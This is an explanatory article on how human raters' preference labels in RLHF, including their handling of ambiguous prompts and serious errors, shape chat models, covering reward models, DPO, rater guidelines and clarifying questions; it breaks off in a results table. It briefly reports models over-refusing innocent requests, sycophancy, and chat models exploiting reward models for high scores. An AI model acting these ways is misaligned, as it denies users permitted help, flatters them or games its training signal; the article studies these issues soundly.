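# How raters' judgements of ambiguous prompts and serious errors shape chat models

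## How human comparisons train a chat model

A chat model is a language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out requests in conversation. Developers build one in two stages, called pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference post-training makes with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been post-trained, named Bush, gave his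 dates in office and stopped.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part of post-training that draws most directly on human judgement. Companies pay raters, whom much of the literature calls labelers or annotators, to compare or score a model's answers. They then train a second model to imitate the raters' preferences, and train the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Raters often have to decide matters that the text leaves open, such as what the user meant by an unclear prompt, or whether a wrong date is worse than a rude tone. The training data usually record only which answer the rater preferred.

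### Example answers and comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that most later work starts from. The researchers used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI said it trained the first ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

The work began with a team of about 40 contractors, who wrote good replies to prompts. Some of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's models and others from the contractors themselves. GPT-3 was then trained to reproduce the replies. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts. It teaches a model what an answer should look like, but it trains the model to match one approved text word by word and doesn't show which of the model's own answers are poor.

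The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a rater ranks them. Each record that a rater chose one answer over another is a preference label. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for this step. Comparisons are appealing partly because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. But a preference label is only a relative verdict. If every answer is wrong, the rater still picks one, and it enters the training data as the chosen answer, just as a correct one would.

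### The reward model

A reward model learns from preference labels to give any answer a single score. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a fine-tuned language model by removing its final layer, which produces words, and having it output one number instead. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for their chat model of 175 billion, partly to save computing power and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

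Raters supply choices and the reward model has to supply scores, so something must connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. Then the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = e^r(x, A) / (e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Add 100 to every score and no prediction changes, so a score of 2 means nothing on its own. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, shifting the scores until the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.)

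Training searches for scores that make the raters' actual choices probable. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

which is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong.

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 80 prefer A. The formula matches that proportion when σ(gap) = 0.8, which means the gap in scores is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. This gap also minimizes the average loss over the 100 labels. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, falls to 0.50 at 1.39, and rises to 0.65 at 3 because the 20 dissenting labels then add a large loss. Real datasets seldom have so many people compare the same pair, so the reward model approximates such proportions by pooling across similar prompts and answers. Split verdicts are common enough for this to matter, since the InstructGPT raters agreed with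 each other only about 73% of the time. The gap of 1.39 reflects how often raters chose A, so it would be the same whether A was slightly tidier than B or B contained a dangerous instruction that a fifth of the raters missed.

Rankings are an efficient way to collect pairwise comparisons. A ranking of K answers implies a judgement on each of its K(K−1)/2 pairs, which means 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine answers at a time, so 33,000 prompts could yield from about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. These pairs are far from independent, because each answer appears in K−1 of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training data at the expense of new cases) after a single pass. They therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt together and divided the loss by the number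 of pairs. This also means that a ranking of nine answers carries no more weight in training than a ranking of four.

### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drift

Once the reward model is trained, the developer no longer needs a rater for every answer. The chat model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT went through this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scores each answer as a whole, so a false sentence in an otherwise excellent answer affects training only to the extent that it lowers the overall score.

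The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and a chat model that optimizes hard against it will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers hold this in check with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. What the chat model maximizes, on average over prompts x and answers y, is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times more likely than it was at the start costs β ln 10, or 2.3β. The average of this log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so practitioners speak of a KL penalty.

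This trade-off has an exact solution. The best attainable model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). For the pair with a gap of 1.39, if the starting model wrote A and B equally often, the ideal trained model with β = 1 writes A four times for each B, which matches the 80–20 split among raters. With β = 0.5 the ratio is 16 to 1. With β = 0.1 it is about a million to 1, so the model almost never writes the answer that one rater in five preferred. Actual training stops well short of this ideal, but the calculation shows that a chat model can learn to give the majority's answer nearly every time even when the reward model accurately represents the raters' disagreement.

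Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, uses the same solution to skip the separate reward model. Solve the expression for the best model backwards, and the score of an answer equals β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the score of one answer from the score of another. The Bradley–Terry loss then becomes

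loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen | x)/π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x)/π_ref(rejected | x)] ),

and the developer can minimize it directly on the chat model, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. It is much simpler to run, and many open models have used it, among them Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3. In its basic form DPO learns from a fixed stock of pairs, with nothing to score the new answers that the model begins to produce along the way. Lambert also notes a numerical oddity: training often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, the rejected one by more, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability flows to answers no rater ever saw. As far as the raters are concerned DPO changes little, because it takes the same labels and makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption about them.

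### Where a rater's judgement can enter

An ambiguous prompt has two or more reasonable readings that call for different answers. For example, "When did the Giants last win the title?" has one answer for New York football and another for San Francisco baseball. Error severity is how much a mistake matters to the person relying on the answer, regardless of how easy it is to notice. A dubious answer sounds plausible but is false, made up or unsupported. A rater's judgement of any of these can influence the chat model at four points: the choice of prompts, the instructions, the form of the label, and the way developers combine and weight the labels.

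Ouyang and colleagues took their prompts mainly from what users had typed into OpenAI's test interface, with at most 200 from any one user, and told raters to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. A skipped prompt produces no label, so the reward model learns nothing from it about how to handle that kind of request. The 31,000 prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage presumably still included unclear ones, since no rater was there to skip them.

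Raters follow instructions about whose reading of a prompt to adopt and which faults to prioritise. For InstructGPT, they had to infer what the user meant. The raters were not the users, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's reading could differ from what the user intended. Once recorded, such a misreading can't be distinguished from any other preference in the data.

The form of the label limits what a rater can express. Lambert describes several common forms: a thumbs up or down on one answer, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and the eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude, which had no tie. A rater who thinks two answers are each right under a different reading of the prompt can mark a tie on the five-point scale, but must prefer one on the eight-point scale. Neither scale lets the rater record the reason.

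Developers combine and weight the raters' judgements after the rating is finished. Most reduce a graded label to chosen and rejected before training, so "A is slightly better" and "A is far better" become the same data point. A few have added a term to the loss for the strength of the preference. The reward model then combines accuracy, tone, length, format and everything else into one number. Averaging within each prompt, as was done for InstructGPT, is also a weighting decision, because it makes every prompt count equally, whatever is at stake in the answer.

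### Human preference labels in 2026

In 2022, human comparisons were central to post-training. They now share that role with two cheaper sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another language model replaces the human rater, often guided by a list of written principles. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct or code passes its tests. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on verifiable rewards, or on rewards from a grading rubric, a standard stage of post-training. Cost explains much of the shift towards AI raters. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human labels are noisy but have little systematic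 bias, while AI labels are consistent but have biases that spread to every model trained on them.

Nobody outside the leading companies can say how much preference data still comes from humans. Lambert, in the edition of his book dated 29 November 2026, writes that the exact balance between human and AI data in the latest models is unknown. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), post-training has moved well beyond human feedback alone, but such feedback "continues to play a central role". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid workers but doesn't say how much of it they do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title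 as Lambert's book, reports that many systems with AI raters keep some human supervision because a bias in the AI judge would otherwise distort what the chat model learns.

NVIDIA's open models give the most detailed public view of this training. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company trained a generative reward model, which is a language model that works through a comparison in text before giving its verdict. NVIDIA trained it on HelpSteer3 (a set of human preferences that the company collected), part of a public collection of votes by Arena website users, and synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused this mixture for RLHF, which was one of several training stages. By October 2026, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), RLHF had become the main training for a specialist "alignment teacher" for chat, with newly collected preference data and some practice in abstention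 (declining to answer when the model does not know).

This suggests that human labels now make up a modest part of post-training overall but a much larger part of what shapes ordinary conversation. This is because a program can check a proof or a piece of code, but a question about the Giants that doesn't mention the sport has no single answer to check against, so a human or AI rater has to decide which reply is better.

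## What raters are told and how they work

A rater comparing two answers often finds that one is more useful and the other more accurate or more cautious. Developers use written instructions to tell raters which quality to prioritize. InstructGPT is still the best documented case, because OpenAI published much of what it told its raters and described how it selected them.

### How OpenAI chose its raters

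OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies labelled data. Candidates took a four-part screening test. They flagged prompts and answers as sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers compared both the flags and the rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to a few prompts that called for tact, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that covered a wide range of these and could not legally hire by demographic group. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the writing, but the researchers used their own judgement to make the final choice.

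Three of the four parts concern sensitive speech. None was designed to test whether a candidate could spot a factual error, although the ranking exercise may have identified some who couldn't.

OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with full-time raters. The researchers trained new raters, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model learns the researchers' preferences as well as the raters', since the researchers write the instructions and decide edge cases.

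The screening's effect is unclear. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, to see whether people who had produced no training data would like the model's answers too. These raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened team. The screening may still have served its main purpose of finding people alert to harmful content, but it evidently wasn't needed to get raters to agree.

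### Helpfulness first in training, truthfulness first in testing

OpenAI's instructions define three qualities. A helpful answer follows the user's intention in clear language and doesn't ramble. A truthful answer is accurate and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer corrects the false premise, and replying "It's not totally clear" counts as a fault. A harmless answer avoids physical, psychological or social harm to people and damage to property, the environment or institutions. Bad real-world advice counts as harm, so a single false statement can make an answer both untruthful and harmful.

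When these qualities conflicted, OpenAI had the raters who labelled its training data put helpfulness to the user first, while those who judged the finished models put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues describe the latter two as "what we really care about".

The main reason was that refusals are difficult to handle. A model that puts harmlessness first must sometimes decline a request. Applications differ in risk, so a developer would want to adjust what the model refuses for each one. A model that has learned to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. The researchers left these design decisions to later work.

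For the final evaluations, raters had a detailed rule for trade-offs. In most cases they ranked the more truthful and harmless answer higher. They preferred the more helpful answer only if all of these conditions held:

1. It was much more helpful than the other answer.
2. It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task did not seem to belong to a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

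When two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters asked which was more likely to harm an end user and ranked that one lower. If they couldn't tell from the task, they marked a tie. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them with the task.

This rule accounts for error severity through the high-stakes exception and the question about harm to the user. The second condition, "slightly less truthful", is less clear. It could mean that an answer departs only a little from the facts, or that its departure has only small consequences. A wrong digit in a dose, for example, is a small departure that can have grave consequences.

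Raters also found it difficult to judge harm for a single answer. Earlier in the project, OpenAI had them mark whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Deciding which of two answers is more likely to hurt someone requires some of the same speculation, though a comparison may be easier.

Instructions can also have unintended effects. OpenAI told raters to reward epistemic humility, a willingness to admit uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes responded that a simple question had no single answer, even when one answer was fairly clear. They did not test this by training a model without the instruction.

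### One pair of answers under both orders

Suppose a user writes, "I have a bad headache. Can I take paracetamol and ibuprofen together, and how should I space them?" Answer A gives a timetable for the day, advises taking the ibuprofen with food and lists people who should avoid it. It also gives the adult limit for paracetamol as 6 grams in 24 hours, when the usual limit is 4. Answer B says most healthy adults can take both, gives the correct limit and refers the user to the packets for everything else.

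Under the training order, a rater would probably choose A. The user asked how to space the two drugs, and only A explains it.

Under the evaluation order, the rater starts out favouring B, which is more truthful and less likely to hurt anyone. The rater can still choose A if it meets all three conditions. A meets the first because it is much more helpful. The second, that A be only slightly less truthful, is debatable. A has only one wrong number among a dozen correct statements, but following it could damage someone's liver. The rater doesn't have to settle this and chooses B, because the subject is medical and A therefore fails the third condition.

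The label has changed from "A over B" to "B over A", neither of which records the dose, and the same pair of texts now pushes the reward model's scores in the opposite direction.

The two orders can agree. A rater might compare a long, useful guide to repotting a cactus, which recommends a pot slightly too wide, with a correct one-line answer. The guide is much more helpful, its mistake is slight and nothing important depends on it, so it meets all three conditions and ranks higher under both orders.

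A rater could also decide that advice containing a dangerous dose is not helpful, and choose B even when the instructions put helpfulness first. OpenAI's definition allows this, since the user presumably wants safe relief from the headache. A rater who doesn't know the limit for paracetamol will choose A under either order. The written priority therefore matters only for errors that a rater notices and treats as separate from helpfulness.

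### Other developers' instructions

Anthropic gave its raters far more freedom. Its 2022 paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes raters who chatted with a model about whatever they liked, saw two replies at each turn and picked one. The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that a large, varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, closely checked set. They told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only answers that were both honest and helpful, but they didn't expect much fact-checking.

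Anthropic also kept most conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness away from the raters. They picked the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations, and the more harmful reply in separate conversations where they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour. The main dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. How much each quality counted then depended on how the researchers mixed the two sets, whereas OpenAI had settled this with a sentence in its instructions to raters. Honesty had no separate set, so raters who saw a useful answer containing a false claim had to decide for themselves how to weigh the two and record a single choice.

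For the main models in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Anthropic used human labels for helpfulness only and relied on an AI model's feedback for harmlessness.

Some instructions leave even more to personal taste. Lambert (2023) based *Comparison Labeling Instructions* partly on OpenAI's guidelines but asked raters only which response was more helpful, which he defined as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Two conscientious raters could follow that definition and disagree about the headache answers, one preferring A because it is complete and the other preferring B because it is safe.

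The guidelines for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data are much longer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and completeness, for coherence and clarity, and for overall helpfulness. Raters also rated its language from simple to complex and from brief to wordy. Then they compared the two answers, mainly on overall helpfulness. That score is supposed to take account of everything else, including correctness, so raters still make the trade-off when they choose it.

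OpenAI's evaluators had to be stricter about high-stakes subjects, whereas HelpSteer3 raters had to flag any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice and leave it unrated. The headache question would therefore have produced no preference label. HelpSteer3 raters did the same with requests for unsafe content, even when the user said it was for a novel. This keeps raters from judging subjects where they could do real damage, but a reward model trained on the remaining data has to extrapolate from safer subjects when a user asks about a drug dose.

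For the prompts that remain, the HelpSteer3 scale for correctness mostly reflects how much of an answer is wrong. A score of 5 means no false information, 3 means a mixture that may include minor inventions, and 1 means the answer is entirely wrong. The deduction for answering in the wrong language depends more directly on the consequences for the user. A reply in English to a Chinese prompt loses 2 points for coherence because the user can probably read English, while a reply in Japanese loses 4. The guidelines have no similar deduction for more serious factual errors, such as a wrong voltage rather than a wrong date.

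### Training and quality checks

Developers have also used different criteria to select raters. Anthropic recruited mainly on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Its researchers reviewed the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced around 80% of the data, and kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations. They chose this criterion because writing was easy to check and they guessed that good writers would also be good judges. They did not select for agreement on the labels, and later found that their raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with similar projects. OpenAI had used 75% agreement as a rough cutoff for hiring. The tasks were different, so selection can't explain the whole gap, but the gap gives little support to the guess that good writers are good judges.

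NVIDIA relied more on qualifications. For HelpSteer3, raters of science and mathematics prompts needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of prompts in other languages had to be fluent in them. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. They could look up facts with a search engine but could not use language models, and they had to justify each preference in a sentence or two. Three to five people judged each pair independently, and NVIDIA discarded outlying votes and pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. For InstructGPT, a single rater labelled most comparisons because using more raters would have cost too much, so only the labels on similar pairs could offset a careless one.

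Several of these controls go back to the first HelpSteer dataset, from 2023. According to Wang and colleagues, prospective raters took a training course and then did preliminary assignments, and only those who passed could join the project. Finished work went through both automated checks and human review.

Training can affect how raters label answers. In HelpSteer3, the raters whom Scale AI managed tended to call one answer "better", the middle of three strengths of preference. A second vendor, Translated, handled the multilingual prompts, and its raters tended to judge the two answers almost equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have taught its raters, deliberately or not, to express stronger preferences. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers were closer in quality. The data can't separate these explanations because the vendors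 worked on different prompts.

### Pay, pace and unfamiliar subjects

OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT raters anonymously, and 19 responded. All 19 found the instructions clear, 17 thought the pay was fair, and about a third found the work repetitive. OpenAI ran the survey itself and roughly half the team didn't answer, so those who did were probably the more contented raters. Still, the team was small and could ask the researchers questions directly, advantages that few raters have today.

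Accounts from Google's contractors are much less positive. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relays Bloomberg interviews from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. Workers at the outsourcing firms Appen and Accenture described reviewing answers at "breakneck speeds", some for as little as $14 an hour. Workers recruited by agencies for Gemini, Bard's successor, told The Christian Science Monitor that recruiters had misled them and that the work burned people out quickly. In September 2025, almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic, a subcontractor that helps train Gemini. Several had complained about differences in pay, according to the news agency AFP.

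These workers' accounts don't show how many labels are wrong because of haste. But a rater in a hurry is likely to cut fact-checking first, because it takes time, while tone and layout are visible at a glance.

GlobalLogic's rule about unfamiliar subjects affects accuracy more directly. OpenAI generally told its InstructGPT raters to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge. Lambert told his to do some light research or skip. GlobalLogic's raters could once skip unfamiliar subjects too, such as coding and mathematics. But Android Authority, drawing on a TechCrunch investigation, reports that under new guidelines they must not skip prompts that need specialised knowledge. Instead, they must "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that the subject is outside their knowledge. They could still skip if much of the prompt or answer was missing or if the content was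 harmful, according to an Engadget report in Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini’s AI answers*. Google replied that its raters do many kinds of tasks across its products and give useful feedback on more than one aspect of an answer.

Google's reply is partly right, because someone who knows no chemistry can still tell whether an explanation is well organised or ignores half the question. But if a developer treats this partial judgement as an overall preference, the more polished answer will tend to be rated higher whether or not it is correct, because the rater can't judge the chemistry in either one. With the note, Google could give such ratings less weight or count them only for style, but it has not said whether it does.

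### Raters who use AI, and what leaked guidelines show

Much of what the public knows about recent rating work at OpenAI comes from leaks to 404 Media, a technology news site. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. According to internal documents, they are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree with users) and to stop presenting itself as human-like. OpenAI hides usernames and tries to remove personal details before contractors see the conversations, but acknowledges that some get through. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

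A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI's rating projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the work of others. The leaked rules for these reviewers forbid them to use AI, including Grammarly and machine translation. The rules also ban AI-detection tools as unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell a rater what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

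Two contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one who admitted using it shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which supplies raters for this work, said its contracts ban language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but there is no reliable count. Reviewers who go by a general impression will miss some offenders and accuse some innocent people.

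A different contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, and doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 80% of careful raters prefer answer A, which corresponds to a gap in scores of 1.39. If one rater in ten chooses at random, A's share falls to 77% and the gap to about 1.21. If that tenth always picks the answer they think is worse, A's share falls to 74% and the gap to about 1.05. A still scores higher in both cases. But when only one person labels a pair, deliberately picking the worse answer reverses the recorded preference.

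Raters who secretly use AI could do more lasting damage than raters who click at random. Random choices favour neither answer, so they weaken a preference in the data without creating a new one. Raters who all consult the same chatbot will tend to share its mistakes, which a reward model can learn as if they were human preferences. The developer would also be paying human rates for AI labels without knowing which labels came from AI.

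The leaks show some of the behaviour that OpenAI wants to correct and how it polices its workforce. But OpenAI has not published a current equivalent of its 2022 trade-off rule, so outsiders can't tell whether its raters now put truthfulness or helpfulness first, or whether that order still changes for medical questions. Outsiders also don't know how many labels the company discards after dismissing the person who made them.

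## Ambiguous prompts and clarifying questions

Raters must decide what the user was asking before they can weigh truthfulness against helpfulness. Most prompts are clear, but when one isn't, the right reply depends on why it is hard to interpret.

### Four kinds of difficult prompt

Like the question about the Giants, "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous, since the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and counts a question as ambiguous if two of its valid answers can't both be true under a single reading. "Where is the Colosseum?" isn't ambiguous by this definition, because the answers Rome, Italy and Europe are all true at once.

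An underspecified prompt has a clear meaning but leaves out information that a good answer depends on. For example, "Suggest a birthday present for my sister" doesn't include her age, her interests or the budget.

A prompt with a false premise assumes something untrue. For example, "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" assumes he won two, but he won only one. A good reply corrects the mistake, since there is nothing to clarify.

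Other prompts are hard but not ambiguous. "How many prime numbers are there below one million?" has one meaning and one answer, 78,498. The rater may need to look up the answer, but asking the user to clarify would not help.

Researchers use these words loosely, and many call any prompt with something missing "underspecified". The kinds also overlap. "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" has a clear meaning but different answers in the United States and Britain, so it fits the first two descriptions.

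### How common ambiguous prompts are

OpenAI's raters flagged 7.9% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model as ambiguous. Annotators for AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset of questions that people had typed into Google, judged about 56% of the questions ambiguous, according to *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024).

Much of the gap comes from the kinds of prompts used. Ouyang and colleagues report that about 46% of the InstructGPT prompts asked the model to generate text and another 11% asked for ideas, while about 15% were questions to answer. A request for a story about a bear at the beach has many good answers, and one good answer doesn't make the others wrong. The prompts were also fairly long, with a median of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 18 for the open questions. AmbigQA, by contrast, consists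 of short factual questions, where a different reading usually means a different answer.

The labellers also had different tasks. InstructGPT's raters flagged ambiguity as one of several details about a prompt, while AmbigQA's annotators had to look for other readings and answer each one. Someone who takes "football" to mean soccer may never notice the other reading unless asked to look for it.

More annotators also find more answers. AmbigQA takes its questions from a larger collection called Natural Questions. In that collection, about 10% of the training questions, with one annotator each, have several distinct answers, compared with 42% of the development questions, with five annotators each. Some of the extra answers differ only in format, such as the weight of a 2004 Chevrolet Cavalier in kilograms and in pounds.

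AmbigQA's annotators also set a low bar for ambiguity. They marked "When did the Soviet Union test its first atomic bomb?" as ambiguous because the answer could be a date, 29 August 1949, or a time, 7:00 a.m. Lee and colleagues used a stricter definition and found that 206 questions labelled "ambiguous" were unambiguous. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and the answers listed as alternatives are a peak, a state and a country that all contain the tree. Their own benchmark includes 1,679 questions from AmbigQA, of which they classed 414, or about a quarter, as ambiguous.

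The InstructGPT figure may be too low. Raters skipped the least clear prompts, which could have left the worst cases out of the count. OpenAI also changed its flags during the project, so raters didn't check every prompt for ambiguity. The two figures suggest that ambiguity is much more common in short factual questions than in requests for writing, though neither is a rate for chat traffic in 2026.

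### What a rater can do with an unclear prompt

A rater can skip an ambiguous prompt or flag it. InstructGPT's raters recorded the flag separately from their ranking. The flag helps researchers describe the data, but the reward model's loss uses only the ranking.

Usually the rater guesses what the user meant. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations list "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it" as an example of helpful behaviour. Raters should not assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" is the American one. An answer should not invent context either. For example, a polite reply to an email shouldn't say that the user is free next weekend, although an email to Socrates may include whatever invented details are needed.

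Raters can also reward a clarifying question. When an instruction is "too confusing", OpenAI's list recommends "asking for clarification and explaining why the instruction is confusing". OpenAI's examples don't show how confusing an instruction has to be, and many ambiguous prompts aren't confusing. A rater in Atlanta may read "What is the capital of Georgia?" without noticing that it could refer to the country, and so have no reason to apply the rule. The guidance on football settles how to rank the answers, but it favours an answer about the wrong sport for an American fan.

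Raters can reward a clarifying question only if one of the model's answers contains it. If none does, even a rater who would prefer a question has to choose the best guess.

### Why labels after a single turn may favour guessing

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the usual way of collecting preference labels teaches chat models to pick one reading and answer it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

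1. A rater sees the conversation so far and compares possible next replies. The conversation stops there.
2. A clarifying question is useful because of the answer it leads to, which the rater never sees.
3. A direct answer looks complete even when it presumes a reading, whereas a question leaves the user's request unfulfilled for now.
4. Raters therefore tend to prefer the direct answer.
5. Training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely, so the model learns to presume.

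Standard preference datasets do work this way, and a clarifying question is clearly of little use without the answer that follows. Whether raters prefer replies that look complete is less certain. Zhang and colleagues call their explanation speculation and didn't test it by asking people to choose between questions and answers. A thoughtful rater could foresee what a question would lead to, and OpenAI's instructions encouraged this in some cases.

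However, single-turn labels can favour guessing even if raters don't care how complete a reply looks. Suppose 60% of raters read "football" as soccer and 40% as American football. They compare a correct answer about soccer with a question asking which sport the user means. The soccer readers choose the answer, and the others choose the question because the answer is about the wrong sport. The soccer answer wins 60% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a gap in scores of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model wrote both replies equally often, the ideal trained model with β = 0.1 would give the soccer answer about 58 times for each time it asked the question, even though asking and then answering correctly would have served everyone.

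Some indirect evidence supports the argument. *STaR-GATE* (2024) cites earlier research that found only a correlation between RLHF and fewer attempts to ask follow-up questions. *CollabLLM* (2025) found that rewarding a model for its immediate reply alone worked less well in training than rewards that also took account of simulated later turns. This suggests that scoring one reply at a time misses something, but it doesn't show that human raters dislike questions, because a language model judged helpfulness in that experiment.

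### Labels after two turns

Zhang and colleagues propose judging a clarifying question by the answer the user eventually gets. Their example is "Who is the highest paid football player?" In May 2024, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini all answered it without asking which sport the user meant. GPT-4 named the soccer players Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, Claude 3 Sonnet named Kylian Mbappé, also a soccer player, and Gemini named Joe Burrow, an American football quarterback.

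The method, which they call double-turn preferences, works like this:

1. Models write six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer to the prompt.
2. The researchers create a simulated user for each answer in the dataset. In the football example, one expects a soccer player and another expects an American football player.
3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question in a way that fits the answer they expect, without giving that answer away. Asked "Do you mean soccer or American football?", they name different sports.
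4. A model answers the original prompt again, now with the user's reply.
5. Each clarifying question is scored by the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they expected. The direct answer is scored in the same way, except that everyone gets the same one.
6. The reply with the higher score becomes the chosen one in the preference label. In a tie between a question and a direct answer, the direct answer wins.

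With k simulated users, the score is

score = (1/k) × (number of users whose final answer matches the one they expected).

Naming the right soccer player satisfies one of the two football users and scores 0.5, while asking which sport the user means can satisfy both and score 1. Asking whether to count endorsement income leaves the sport unclear, so it will probably score 0.5 at best and lose to the direct answer under the rule for ties. The same rule discourages questions about unambiguous prompts, because no question can score higher than a direct answer that already satisfies everyone.

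The method takes the user's time into account only when breaking ties. A clarifying question that satisfies one more user in ten is preferred to the direct answer, even though all ten have to reply to it. The method also gives every recorded answer equal weight, however few people want it. For example, AmbigQA has two answers about the Soviet bomb, and a user who wanted the time of day would count as much as one who wanted the date.

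Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They created double-turn preferences from about 65,000 questions in Natural Questions, trained on these with DPO and tested the models on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of expected answers it finds.

| F1 on all test questions | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
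|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
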